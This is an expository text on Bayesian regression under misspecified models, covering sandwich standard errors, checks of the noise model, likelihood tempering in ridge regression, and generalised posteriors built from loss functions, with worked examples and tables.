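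Observations far from zero do most to determine the slope, and in this example they are also the noisiest. Suppose instead that the error variance is 2 for the half of the observations closest to x = 0 and zero for the rest. The average error variance is still 1, but the sampling variance of the slope falls to 0.14/n, a seventh of the posterior variance, so the intervals are much too wide. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the ratio of the sampling variance to the posterior variance can take any value from zero to infinity. They expect ratios above one to be more common, since noise and curvature tend to be greatest at the extremes of a predictor.

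Curvature alone also changes the variance. When y = x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, there is no noise, but the fitted slope still varies between samples because each sample has different values of x. The slope's sampling variance is 0.048/n, whereas treating the misfit as noise with variance 0.0125 gives 0.0375/n.

Buja and colleagues also compared the two kinds of standard error on real data, in a regression about homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. For the percentage of land in industrial use, the usual standard error is 0.321 and the sandwich one is 0.592, so using the sandwich error reduces the t-value, the estimate divided by its standard error, from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich error is smaller than the usual one, at 0.108 compared with 0.187.

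Luo and Ji (2026) found a larger gap in simulations in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*. They estimated an indirect effect, the product of two regression slopes, by fitting Gaussian models to data with heavy-tailed errors whose spread grew with the predictors. The 95% intervals based on the posterior standard deviation covered the average estimate 71% of the time at 200 observations and 58% of the time at 1,000. When the errors were Gaussian with equal variance, coverage was between 93% and 97%.

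Bochkina notes that when the true distribution is unknown, the sandwich covariance is the lower bound for unbiased estimators of the KL-optimal parameter. The extra width therefore reflects a limit on how precisely an analyst who doesn't know how the noise behaves can estimate that parameter. In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, Müller (2013) finds that replacing the ordinary posterior with a Gaussian that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance generally leads to decisions with lower expected loss over repeated samples.

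### A wrong spread and a wrong target

In the example with error variance x², the posterior is centred on the true slope but is too narrow. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 1/3 gives the data less weight and triples the posterior variance, so the interval then covers the true slope 95% of the time. Choosing η is harder when the true variance is unknown, and there are separate methods for doing so.

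Even in this easy case, a better noise model would help more than a smaller η. An analyst who knew that the error variance was x² would weight each observation by 1/x², which makes the slope estimate the average of y/x, with a sampling variance of exactly 1/n. The smaller η corrects the interval for the ordinary estimate, but that estimate is still only as precise as the weighted one would be with a third of the data.

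With several coefficients, one exponent may not correct every interval. In the Los Angeles regression, the sandwich variance is 3.29 times the usual one for industrial land and 0.32 times for income. An exponent of 0.3 would roughly correct the interval for industrial land, but the variance for income, already three times too large, would become ten times too large. Jewson makes the general point that a single exponent cannot match the sandwich covariance for all parameters.

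Changing the likelihood exponent η does not help when the KL-optimal parameter is the wrong thing to estimate. Suppose 90% of observations come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 10% all equal 10. An analyst fits a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1. The KL-optimal mean is the population mean, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The population median m is about 0.14, the solution of 0.9Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. Under a flat prior, the posterior at any η is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean with variance 1/(ηn), so changing η changes the interval's width but not its centre.

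With 1,000 observations and a sample mean of exactly 1, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.94 to 1.06. The population variance is 9.9, so η = 1/9.9 gives the right coverage for the mean and widens the interval to 0.80 to 1.20, which still excludes the median, 0.14. To include the median, the analyst would have to reduce η to about 0.005, which makes 1,000 observations count as five, and the interval would exclude it again once more data came in. A Gaussian prior centred on zero would pull the estimate towards the median when η is small, but only because zero happens to be on the same side of the mean as the median.

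Whether a mean of 1 is wrong depends on the purpose. If the tens are large insurance claims, the insurer needs the average because it has to pay them. If they are an error code from a faulty sensor, the analyst wants the centre of the other 90%, and the median gets close to it without anyone identifying the bad readings. Moving the contamination from 10 to 100 moves the KL-optimal mean from 1 to 10 but does not change the median. Jewson explains that this sensitivity comes from log-loss, because a few implausible observations can dominate the total. The remedy is a model with heavier tails or a different loss function.

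### Checking the noise model

The easiest first check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values, against each predictor and against the fitted values. A funnel or bow tie shows that the variance changes, a bend shows that the relationship is curved, and isolated points show heavy tails. In the example with error variance x², the residuals spread out as x moves away from zero in either direction.

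Ridge regression makes the residual plot harder to interpret, because its residuals satisfy Xᵀr = λβ̂, where r is the vector of residuals. They therefore tend to slope with a predictor even when the model is right. For the three points with λ = 2, Σxr is 1.625 instead of zero. With enough observations, it is better to plot the residuals of an unpenalised fit. The plot may also not show a pattern that involves two predictors together, or dependence between observations unless the residuals are plotted in time order or by group. An extreme value of x may pull the line so close to its own observation that the residual looks ordinary.

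The next step is a formal test for changing variance, or heteroskedasticity, such as the one White proposed in 1980. The analyst regresses the squared residuals on the predictors, their squares and their products, and multiplies the R² of that regression by n. If the variance is constant, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each term. When the error variance is x² and the errors are Gaussian at each x, the R² is about 0.25, so 100 observations give a statistic of roughly 25, against a 5% threshold of 6.0. A simpler version that uses x without its square would detect almost nothing, because the variance is the same at x and −x.

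A small sample can hide a serious problem from this test, and a very large one can make a harmless problem significant. Curvature in the mean can also trigger it. Nor does a significant result mean that the interval for a particular coefficient is wrong, since the variance may change in a way that has no connection with the predictor of interest. Buja and colleagues therefore test each coefficient separately. For a single predictor with mean zero, their statistic is

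n · Σr²x² / (Σr² · Σx²)

which estimates the ratio of the sandwich variance to the usual one. With several predictors, x stands for what remains of the predictor after regressing it on the others. Shuffling the squared residuals many times shows how far the ratio strays from one by chance. In the Los Angeles data, the ratio of 3.29 for industrial land falls just outside the central 95% of the shuffled values, while a ratio of 2.07 for vacant housing falls well inside.

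The third check compares the posterior standard deviations with sandwich standard errors. For ridge regression, the estimated sandwich covariance is

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

where xᵢ is the vector of predictors for observation i. It measures the variation of the ridge estimate around its own average and leaves out the bias from shrinkage, so the comparison is clearest when the penalty is weak. Resampling whole rows of the data and refitting, known as the bootstrap, gives similar answers. For posteriors that need simulation, Luo and Ji use a shortcut that requires only the draws from one run. For each observation they compute the covariance, across draws, between its log-likelihood and the quantity of interest. The variation in these covariances gives the standard error. In a regression with one predictor, a flat prior and known σ², the covariance for observation i is rᵢxᵢ/Σx²,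 which leads back to the sandwich formula. In their simulations of the indirect effect, this method raised coverage under the wrong model to between 92% and 94%.

The sandwich estimate needs plenty of data. For the three points under a flat prior, it gives a standard error of 0.235, against 0.267 from the model with σ² = 1, but three residuals are too few to conclude that the posterior is too wide. Heavy tails can make the estimate unreliable in larger samples too, because the formula depends on fourth powers of the data. Under heavy tails, Luo and Ji's standard errors for the indirect effect were 32% to 51% below the true value, even though coverage was nearly right.

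The comparison cannot detect dependence between observations unless the analyst knows its structure. When the clerk enters every observation twice, the posterior variance and the sandwich estimate both halve, so their ratio is unchanged. Summing rx within each pair of duplicates before squaring corrects the sandwich estimate, but the analyst must know which rows belong together. *Covariance Identification from Regression Residuals* (2026) proves that no calculation from the residuals can recover the sandwich variance if the correlation between errors is unrestricted. The comparison also fails to detect a wrong target. If the analyst of the contaminated data estimates the variance as well, the Gaussian model and the sandwich formula both give 9.9/n for the variance of the mean.

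The last check compares squared prediction errors on held-out data with the variance that the model predicts for them. The average over all the new observations is nearly useless here, because the KL-optimal σ² equals the average squared error by construction. In the example with error variance x², the predicted and actual averages are both 1, and 95% prediction intervals for new values of y cover about 93.5% of them, although the interval for the slope has only 74% coverage. Splitting the observations by distance from zero shows the mismatch: the mean squared error is 0.14 in the half nearest zero and 1.86 in the other half. For the contaminated data with a fitted variance of 9.9, the average also matches, but the 95% prediction interval runs from −5.2 to 7.2 and contains none of the tens. Held-out data from the same source have the same defects, so they will not reveal a biased sample or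 a sensor that always reads too high.

A newer check compares the ordinary posterior with one fitted to make good predictions. The 2025 paper *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* applies it to estimating seismic velocities underground. The two posteriors are almost identical when the assumed sensor positions are right, but differ clearly when the positions are wrong. In that case, the ordinary posterior is overconfident near the sensors but wider than the prediction-fitted one in the central region, so a wrong model does not always make a posterior too narrow.

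An analyst who suspects a particular fault can also simulate it. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (Luo, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) adapts a procedure that repeatedly draws a parameter from the prior, generates data from the assumed truth, computes the posterior, and records the posterior probability below the drawn value. These probabilities should be uniform between 0 and 1, but with error variance x² and a weak prior, about 26% of them would fall in the outer 5% of the range. The simulation shows how much damage the fault would do, but not whether the real data have it.

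## Raising the likelihood to a power in ridge regression

In the example with error variance x², raising the likelihood to the power 1/3 tripled the posterior variance of the slope but did not move its centre, because the prior carried almost no weight. Under a Gaussian prior, the exponent also moves the centre. An exponent below 1 reduces the weight of the data relative to the prior, so the prior pulls the slope further towards zero.

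The tempered posterior is the prior times the likelihood to the power η, rescaled to integrate to one:

π_η(β | data) ∝ π(β) · f(data | β)^η

With Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and independent Gaussian priors of variance τ², minus its logarithm is

η‖y − Xβ‖² / (2σ²) + ‖β‖² / (2τ²) + constant

Multiplying by 2σ²/η gives the ridge objective again, with a larger or smaller penalty:

‖y − Xβ‖² + (σ²/(ητ²)) ‖β‖² + constant

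So if λ = σ²/τ² is the penalty under ordinary Bayes, the tempered estimate is ridge with penalty λ/η. The posterior is Gaussian, with

mean = (XᵀX + (λ/η)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

covariance = (ηXᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

For one predictor, the posterior precision is η · Σx²/σ² + 1/τ². The exponent η scales the data's contribution and leaves the prior's unchanged.

Published versions of these formulas are worth testing on a small example before use. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) gives the right covariance, but its formula for the tempered mean has an extra factor of η on XᵀX. For the three points with σ² = 1, τ² = 1/2 and η = 1/2, that formula gives a slope of 1.18 instead of the correct 13/18, or 0.722. The least-squares slope is 0.929, and shrinkage towards zero cannot produce a steeper one.

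### From the prior to least squares

As η approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit and the posterior returns to the prior, with slope 0 and variance τ². As η grows, the penalty disappears, the slope approaches the least-squares value of 13/14, and the variance shrinks to zero. At η = 10, the slope is 0.915 with a standard deviation of 0.084. A flat prior also centres the posterior on the least-squares slope, but with a standard deviation of 0.267, so the large-η limit matches the least-squares estimate but not its uncertainty.

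With several predictors, tempering affects some combinations of coefficients more than others. For the two correlated predictors whose XᵀX has eigenvalues 19 and 1, with the same σ² and τ², lowering η from 1 to 1/2 doubles the penalty from 2 to 4. The ridge estimate of the sum of the coefficients then falls from 90% to 83% of its least-squares value, and the estimate of their difference falls from 33% to 20%. The posterior variance rises by 83% for the sum but only 20% for the difference, because the prior already supplied most of the posterior precision for the difference.

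The size of the data set matters too, since η and n enter the precision as a product. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, work out what happens when η shrinks as the data grow. The posterior still narrows around the maximum likelihood estimate if η falls more slowly than 1/n. The gap between the posterior mean and that estimate becomes negligible relative to the standard error only if η falls more slowly than 1/√n. A ridge regression example shows why the mean needs the stricter condition. Suppose n = 10,000, x has mean square 1, σ² = 1, τ² = 1/2 and the least-squares slope is 1, with a standard error of 0.01. At η = 0.1 the penalty is 20 and the slope falls by 0.002, a fifth of a standard error. At η = 0.01, which is 1/√n, the penalty is 200 and the slope falls by 0.02, or two standard errors. An analyst who chooses a very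 small η to make the intervals wide enough may therefore add a bias as large as the error the intervals were meant to cover.

### Three operations on the three points

Tempering is easy to confuse with tightening the prior or raising the whole posterior to a power. The table shows each operation applied to the three points with σ² = 1, starting from τ² = 1/2. The last row combines tempering with a wider prior.

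| Operation | Slope | Posterior variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 0.8125 | 1/16 | 0.32 to 1.30 |
| Likelihood to the power 1/2 | 0.722 | 1/9 | 0.07 to 1.38 |
| Ordinary Bayes with τ² halved to 1/4 | 0.722 | 1/18 | 0.26 to 1.18 |
| Whole posterior squared | 0.8125 | 1/32 | 0.47 to 1.16 |
| Likelihood to the power 1/2, τ² doubled to 1 | 0.8125 | 1/8 | 0.12 to 1.51 |

Tempering and the tighter prior both produce a penalty of 4, and hence the same slope. But tempering widens the posterior because it gives the data less weight, while the tighter prior narrows it by adding information. Whatever the data, the posterior variance under tempering is 1/η times the variance under the tighter prior.

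Squaring the posterior leaves the slope where it was, since raising a density to a power never moves its peak.

A point estimate therefore cannot show which operation someone performed. A reported slope of 0.722 fits any η and τ² whose product is 1/4, and a slope of 0.8125 fits any whose product is 1/2. The posterior variance distinguishes the operations if the report also states σ²: a penalty of 4 and a precision of 9 imply η(14 + 4) = 9, so η = 1/2. In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a p-value that compares the data with simulations from the tempered posterior. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, for the Gaussian linear model, this p-value cannot distinguish one η from another.

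The table also shows that η changes shrinkage and spread together. To widen the posterior without moving the slope, the analyst has to replace τ² by τ²/η, as in the last row, which is the same as raising the whole posterior, prior included, to the power η. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that with a Gaussian prior, a power 1/T on the whole posterior equals a power 1/T on the likelihood with the prior variance multiplied by T. For the squared posterior, T = 1/2, so η = 2, τ² becomes 1/4, and the precision is 28 + 4 = 32.

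With other priors, the power can change the prior's shape as well as its width. A Laplace prior stays Laplace with a smaller scale, but Kapoor and colleagues show that a Student's t prior gains degrees of freedom. A standard Cauchy prior, which has no mean or variance, becomes a distribution with variance 1 when squared. Squaring a posterior built on a Cauchy prior therefore in effect gives up the heavy tails that were probably the reason for choosing that prior.

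The right operation depends on the source of the error. For the clerk's duplicated rows, tempering the likelihood with η = 1/2 gives a posterior precision of 14 + 2 = 16 and a slope of 0.8125, the same as for the original three rows. Raising the whole six-row posterior to the power 1/2 gives a precision of 15 and a slope of 0.867, because it also halves the prior precision, which needed no correction.

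Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, describe a case for raising the whole posterior to a power instead of only the likelihood. They study an approximation that treats the coefficients as independent and gets the posterior mean right but the spread wrong. For the two correlated predictors above, it gives the sum of the coefficients a variance of 0.167, compared with 0.095 under the exact posterior. Raising the approximate posterior to the power 1.75 corrects this variance without changing the posterior mean, whereas tempering the likelihood would change the mean. It also further shrinks the variance of the difference between the coefficients, which is already four times too small, so the correction suits predictions at points that resemble the training data.

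### Tempering as a larger noise variance

When σ² is known, tempering the likelihood with exponent η is the same as ordinary Bayes with noise variance σ²/η, because both likelihoods depend on β only through exp(−ηS(β)/(2σ²)). *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) describes this as replacing the standard deviation σ by σ/√η. For the three points, an exponent of 1/2 is the same as assuming σ² = 2 instead of 1.

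This equivalence holds for the coefficients but not for predictions. To predict a new y, Grünwald and van Ommen average the original density, with noise variance σ², over the tempered posterior. At x = 1 and η = 1/2, this gives a predictive variance of 1 + 1/9 = 1.11, while ordinary Bayes with σ² = 2 gives 2 + 1/9 = 2.11. The smaller variance is right if the analyst tempered because rows were duplicated, since each measurement still has noise variance 1, and the larger is right if the assumed σ² was too low.

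### When the noise variance is unknown

In most regressions, σ² must be estimated along with the coefficients. The usual conjugate prior, meaning one whose posterior has the same form, is the normal–inverse-gamma. Under this prior, σ² has density proportional to (σ²)^−(a₀+1) · exp(−b₀/σ²), and β given σ² is Gaussian with mean m₀ and covariance σ²V₀. Setting m₀ = 0 and V₀ = I/λ gives the ridge prior in which each coefficient has variance σ²/λ, proportional to the noise variance.

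Multiplying this prior by the tempered likelihood produces a power of σ² and an exponential of −1/(2σ²) times

Q(β) = η‖y − Xβ‖² + (β − m₀)ᵀV₀⁻¹(β − m₀)

plus the term in b₀. Q is a quadratic whose lowest point is m_η, so it equals (β − m_η)ᵀV_η⁻¹(β − m_η) + Q(m_η), where

V_η = (V₀⁻¹ + ηXᵀX)⁻¹

m_η = V_η(V₀⁻¹m₀ + ηXᵀy)

Given σ², then, β is Gaussian with mean m_η and covariance σ²V_η. Integrating over β leaves an inverse-gamma distribution for σ² with

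a_η = a₀ + ηn/2

b_η = b₀ + (η/2)‖y − Xm_η‖² + ½(m_η − m₀)ᵀV₀⁻¹(m_η − m₀)

The formula for b_η that Grünwald and van Ommen published in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2017 omits the last term of the expression above, ending after the squared residuals. They corrected it in their 2018 revision of the longer preprint, where they thank Tom Viering for finding the error. The corrected formula is written in the equivalent form b₀ + ½[ηyᵀy + m₀ᵀV₀⁻¹m₀ − m_ηᵀV_η⁻¹m_η].

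A direct calculation with the three points confirms the correction. Take λ = 2, a₀ = 2 and b₀ = 1, so that the prior mean of σ², b₀/(a₀ − 1), is 1. At η = 1, integrating out the slope leaves the observations jointly Gaussian given σ², with covariance σ²(I + xxᵀ/2), and yᵀ(I + xxᵀ/2)⁻¹y is 14 − 169/16 = 55/16. Adding half of that to b₀ gives 2.72, which matches the corrected formula. The journal's formula gives 2.06. The posterior mean of σ² is 1.09 by the corrected formula and 0.82 by the journal's; at η = 1/2, it is 1.23 and 0.93. The missing term is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the estimate of σ² too small and the intervals too narrow, most of all when the data disagree with the prior mean.

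With σ² unknown, η and 1/σ² no longer do the same job. The full tempered likelihood is

(2πσ²)^(−ηn/2) · exp(−η‖y − Xβ‖² / (2σ²))

The exponential depends on η and σ² only through the ratio η/σ², but the factor in front depends on them separately. For any fixed β, the tempered likelihood peaks where σ² equals the average squared residual, whatever η is. Tempering therefore doesn't change this estimate of the noise variance but makes it less certain, as if there were ηn observations instead of n.

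Writing the noise variance as σ²/η imitates tempering only if σ² is fixed. If σ² is estimated, its estimate shrinks to about η times the average squared residual, which cancels the change and leaves the posterior for the slope about as narrow as before. Raising the likelihood to the power η widens the posterior even when σ² is estimated, and with many observations the variance of the slope is about 1/η times the ordinary one.

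Tightening the prior doesn't reproduce the tempered posterior here either. Ordinary Bayes with V₀ multiplied by η gives the same coefficient estimates as the tempered posterior, but Grünwald and van Ommen note that it gives a different posterior for σ². For the three points with η = 1/2, the tempered posterior has a mean σ² of 1.23 and a slope variance of 0.137, while the tighter prior gives 1.32 and 0.073.

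### Names for the exponent and the posterior

Most of the vocabulary comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Some authors treat the log-loss alone as the energy, so the temperature applies only to the likelihood, while others add minus the log prior to the energy, so it applies to the whole posterior. Both groups have used the word "tempered".

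Recent papers mostly use different terms for raising only the likelihood to a power and raising the whole posterior to a power. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reserves "tempering" for the likelihood. It calls the whole posterior raised to the power 1/T "cold" when T is below 1 and "warm" when T is above 1. The term "cold posterior" goes back to *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), which found that such posteriors predict better in neural networks. But *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) and *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) define the tempered posterior as a power of the whole posterior. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by using the terms "likelihood-tempering" and "full-tempering".

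| Name | Usual meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| power, fractional or α-posterior | prior × likelihood^η | the exponent may be written α or γ |
| tempered posterior | prior × likelihood^η | some authors raise the prior too |
| generalised or Gibbs posterior | prior × exp(−η × total loss) | with log-loss, this is the tempered posterior |
| cold posterior | (prior × likelihood)^(1/T), T < 1 | some authors raise only the likelihood |
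| learning rate, inverse temperature | η | "temperature" may mean η or 1/η |

The symbols can be as misleading as the names. *Symmetrized Sinkhorn-Gibbs Inference for Oscillatory Inverse Problems* (2026) writes the inverse temperature as λ, the usual letter for a ridge penalty, although increasing the inverse temperature reduces shrinkage and increasing the penalty has the opposite effect. Aitchison's λ divides the log-likelihood, so it is 1/η. When a paper leaves the definition unclear but reports a Gaussian linear model at several temperatures, coefficients that stay the same across temperatures show that the prior was raised to the power as well.

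## Updating beliefs from a loss function

Raising the likelihood to a power changes how much weight the data get, but with enough data the posterior still concentrates on the KL-optimal parameter. An analyst who wants the slope that predicts best in absolute error, or the median of a contaminated population, has to replace log-loss with another loss. In 2016, Bissiri and colleagues published a general method for updating beliefs with other losses.

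The analyst begins by naming the quantity of interest as the minimiser of an expected loss:

θ* = the value of θ that minimises E[l(θ, z)]

Here z is one observation (a pair of x and y in regression), and the expectation is over the unknown distribution that produces the data. The analyst doesn't need to model that distribution.

The next step is to choose a prior for θ*. If θ* is a median, the prior describes beliefs about the median itself, which may be easier to form than beliefs about the parameters of a model. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, give the medical example of estimating which cutoff in a measured change, such as a fall in blood pressure, best predicts whether patients feel better. Doctors may well know something about this cutoff, while hardly anyone has real knowledge of the shape parameter of a gamma distribution.

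Naming the quantity narrows the choice of loss but does not always settle it. The mean minimises expected squared error, but for positive outcomes it also minimises the expected value of log θ + y/θ. Squared error treats an error of 10 the same at any scale, and the other loss treats it as less serious when θ is large. Once the analyst has picked a loss, the update is

π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) · exp(−η · Σ l(θ, zᵢ))

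This is the generalised posterior. The analyst must check that the integral of the right-hand side is positive and finite.

For the three points, we use absolute error as the loss, with η = 1 and the Gaussian prior of variance 1/2. Every slope between 2/3 and 1 gives the same minimum total absolute error, and the prior favors the smallest of these slopes, so the posterior mode is 2/3. The posterior mean is 0.78, and the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 1.40. Ridge regression with the same prior and σ² = 1 gave 0.8125, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.30.

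Squared-error loss leads back to ridge regression itself. Minus the log of the generalised posterior is then ηS(β) + β²/(2τ²) plus a constant, which is the ridge objective with

λ = 1/(2ητ²)

Setting η = 1/(2σ²) recovers λ = σ²/τ². An analyst can therefore use ridge regression and its posterior without claiming the noise is Gaussian, but must choose η without a noise model.

The information can also be non-random, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero. For this remark, Bissiri and colleagues suggest the loss wθ² for some positive w, which is a ridge penalty if θ is a regression slope. Updating a flat prior with this loss gives a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(2w), so one can read the penalty as a piece of data instead of a prior.

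### A compromise between the data and the prior

The first derivation treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. Bissiri and colleagues score every candidate distribution q over θ by adding two terms. One is the average loss of θ under q, and the other is the KL divergence of q from the prior. With L(θ) for the total loss on the data, the score is

J(q) = η · E_q[L(θ)] + KL(q, π)

The KL divergence takes the candidate q as its first argument and the prior as its second. Minimizing the loss term alone would put all of q's probability on the θ with the lowest loss, while minimizing the KL term alone would make q equal to the prior.

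The minimiser takes a few lines to find. Let Z be the integral of π(θ)exp(−ηL(θ)), and let q* be the generalised posterior, π(θ)exp(−ηL(θ))/Z. Taking logarithms gives

log q*(θ) = log π(θ) − ηL(θ) − log Z

Substituting this into the divergence of q from q* gives

KL(q, q*) = E_q[log q − log π] + η · E_q[L] + log Z = J(q) + log Z

So J(q) = KL(q, q*) − log Z. The term log Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q = q*, so the generalised posterior is the unique minimiser.

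To illustrate the trade-off between average loss and divergence from the prior, suppose three hypotheses have a uniform prior and total losses of 1, 1 and 3, and η = 1. The prior scores 1.667. Splitting all the probability equally between the first two hypotheses lowers the average loss to 1 but adds a divergence of 0.405, for a score of 1.405. The generalised posterior gives those two hypotheses 0.468 each and the third 0.063, and scores 1.340.

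The reading of Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem is older than its use for updating beliefs from a loss function. *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces it to work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan in 1975.

The proof shows that q* minimises J, but an analyst still needs a reason to minimise J. Bissiri and colleagues justify the first term by expected-utility theory, under which people rank uncertain prospects by their average loss. They justify the second by order coherence, which they say only the KL divergence satisfies. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, point out that expected-utility theory cannot justify all of J. If it did, an optimal q could always be a single point, since averaging over several values of θ never beats the best one. Any spread in the posterior therefore depends on the KL penalty, which is justified by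 coherence.

### Why order coherence leads to an exponential

The second derivation does not mention a distance from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues ask what an updating rule must look like if it takes a prior and a loss for each θ and returns a posterior. They make five assumptions:

1. Updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as a single update on the sum of their losses.
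2. Restricting the prior to a set of values and then updating gives the same result as updating first and restricting afterwards.
3. If the loss rises on some set of values and stays the same elsewhere, the posterior probability of that set falls.
4. If every value has the same loss, the posterior equals the prior.
5. Adding a constant to every loss changes nothing.

Their Theorem 1 states that, when θ has three possible values, only the exponential rule satisfies all five.

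The three hypotheses show what the first assumption rules out. Suppose their losses are 0, 1 and 2 on the first observation and 1, 0 and 1 on the second, so the totals are 1, 1 and 3. The table compares several rules for weighting the uniform prior.

| Weight | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−loss) | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 |
| exp(−loss/2) | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |
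| exp(−2 × loss) | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 |
| 1/(1 + loss) | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 |
| exp(−average loss) | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |

The weight 1/(1 + loss) falls as the loss grows, but it gives the third hypothesis a probability of 0.143 or 0.200 depending on how the analyst groups the data. The last row matters in practice because many programs average the loss over observations by default. A posterior built from the average loss gives ten thousand observations no more influence than one.

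The argument that only an exponential works starts from the posterior odds of one value of θ, A, against another, B. By the second assumption, these odds depend only on the prior odds and the losses at A and B, provided the rule ignores losses at values with zero prior probability. By the fifth, only the difference between the two losses matters. Let F(r, d) be the posterior odds when the prior odds are r and B's loss exceeds A's by d. The fourth assumption gives F(r, 0) = r.

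Now add a third value, C. The odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. Suppose A and B have equal losses and prior odds r, while B and C have equal prior probabilities and C's loss is higher by d. Then

F(r, d) = r · F(1, d)

The posterior odds are therefore the prior odds times a multiplier m(d) = F(1, d), which does not depend on the prior. Order coherence requires

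m(d₁) · m(d₂) = m(d₁ + d₂)

Doubling the loss difference must square the multiplier, and halving it must replace the multiplier with its square root. Since the third assumption makes m increasing, the only solutions are m(d) = exp(ηd) with η > 0.

This argument needs at least three values. With only A and B, an analyst could define the new odds r′ by r′ − 1/r′ = r − 1/r + d, where r is the prior odds and d is the loss difference. Starting from even odds, a loss difference of 1 gives odds of 1.618, and another difference of 1 gives 2.414, the same as a single update with a difference of 2. This rule satisfies all five assumptions but is not exponential. It fails once there is a third value, because prior odds of 2 would then have to become 2 × 1.618 = 3.236 after a difference of 1, whereas the rule gives 2.851.

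A regression slope can take infinitely many values. Bissiri and colleagues argue that the way people update should not depend on how many values θ can take, so if only one rule is possible for three values, that rule is the only candidate in general. They add that the uniqueness proof extends easily to countably many values, but that a separate proof for a continuous parameter would need more work.

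The assumptions do not determine η. Any positive value gives coherent updates, as the first three rows of the table show, because exp(−ηa) · exp(−ηb) = exp(−η(a + b)). Bissiri and colleagues treat η as part of the loss and give separate rules for setting it. Coherence does require η to be the same for every batch. An analyst who estimates a new η from each batch will generally get a different posterior from one who estimates it once from all the data.

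Ridge regression with a fixed prior and fixed σ² also passes the test. With σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/2, updating on the first of the three points gives a slope of 1/3 and a precision of 3. Using that posterior as the prior for the other two points gives a slope of 13/16 and a precision of 16, the same as updating on all three points at once.

### Choosing a loss for regression

The loss determines which observations influence the estimate. The table shows the estimate each loss gives with unlimited data from the earlier contaminated population, in which 90% of observations centre on 0 and the rest equal 10. In the table, r is the residual.

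| Loss | Formula | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | r² | 1.00 |
| Huber | r²/2 up to \|r\| = 1.345, then linear | 0.18 |
| Absolute | \|r\| | 0.14 |
| Density power | −2 · √f(y), with f Gaussian and variance 1 | 0.00 |

Under squared error, an observation's pull on the estimate is proportional to its distance from the estimate. Absolute error gives every observation the same pull. Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, behaves like squared error for small residuals and like absolute error for large ones, so it keeps most of the precision of least squares when the noise is Gaussian. Under the density-power loss, an observation far from the centre has almost no pull.

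Tukey's biweight loss also ignores distant observations, since it is constant beyond a cutoff. Because the loss is bounded, exp(−loss) stays above a positive constant and its integral over all slopes is infinite. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) therefore pairs Tukey's loss with a proper prior, which makes the posterior proper. The choice of cutoff trades resistance to outliers against precision. *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* (2021) notes that statisticians have debated this trade-off for at least 60 years.

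Some analysts want to keep their probability model and change only how they measure its distance from the truth. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, do this by replacing the KL divergence with another divergence and deriving the loss from that. For the density power divergence with a tuning constant a, the loss is

−f(y)ᵃ/a + ∫ f(z)¹⁺ᵃ dz / (1 + a)

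As a approaches 0, this loss behaves like log-loss. In regression with fixed σ², the integral does not depend on the slope, so it has no effect. When σ² is unknown, the integral is needed because without it the loss would favour a density that is extremely high at a single observation.

Jewson and colleagues tested five divergences on regressions in which the error variance grows with one predictor. They simulated 200 observations 50 times, with between 1 and 20 predictors. With 20 predictors, the squared error summed over the coefficients and averaged over the simulations was 0.29 under ordinary Bayes and 0.16 under the density power divergence with a = 0.5. With one predictor, the benefit was small, with errors of 0.03 and 0.02. The fitted noise variance with 20 predictors was 2.38 under ordinary Bayes and 1.27 under the density power divergence. The true average error variance is 2.43,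 so the smaller figure describes the bulk of the data and would be a poor estimate of the average squared error.

They also fitted a simple time-series model to data with bursts of extra noise. The root mean squared error in predicting the underlying series was 1.87 for ordinary Bayes and 1.07 for an update based on the Hellinger divergence, which compares the square roots of two densities. When the model was correct, the errors were 0.49 and 0.48. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was wrong about the noise, which is the kind of error these losses are meant to handle. The results don't show how the losses behave when the model is wrong about the mean.

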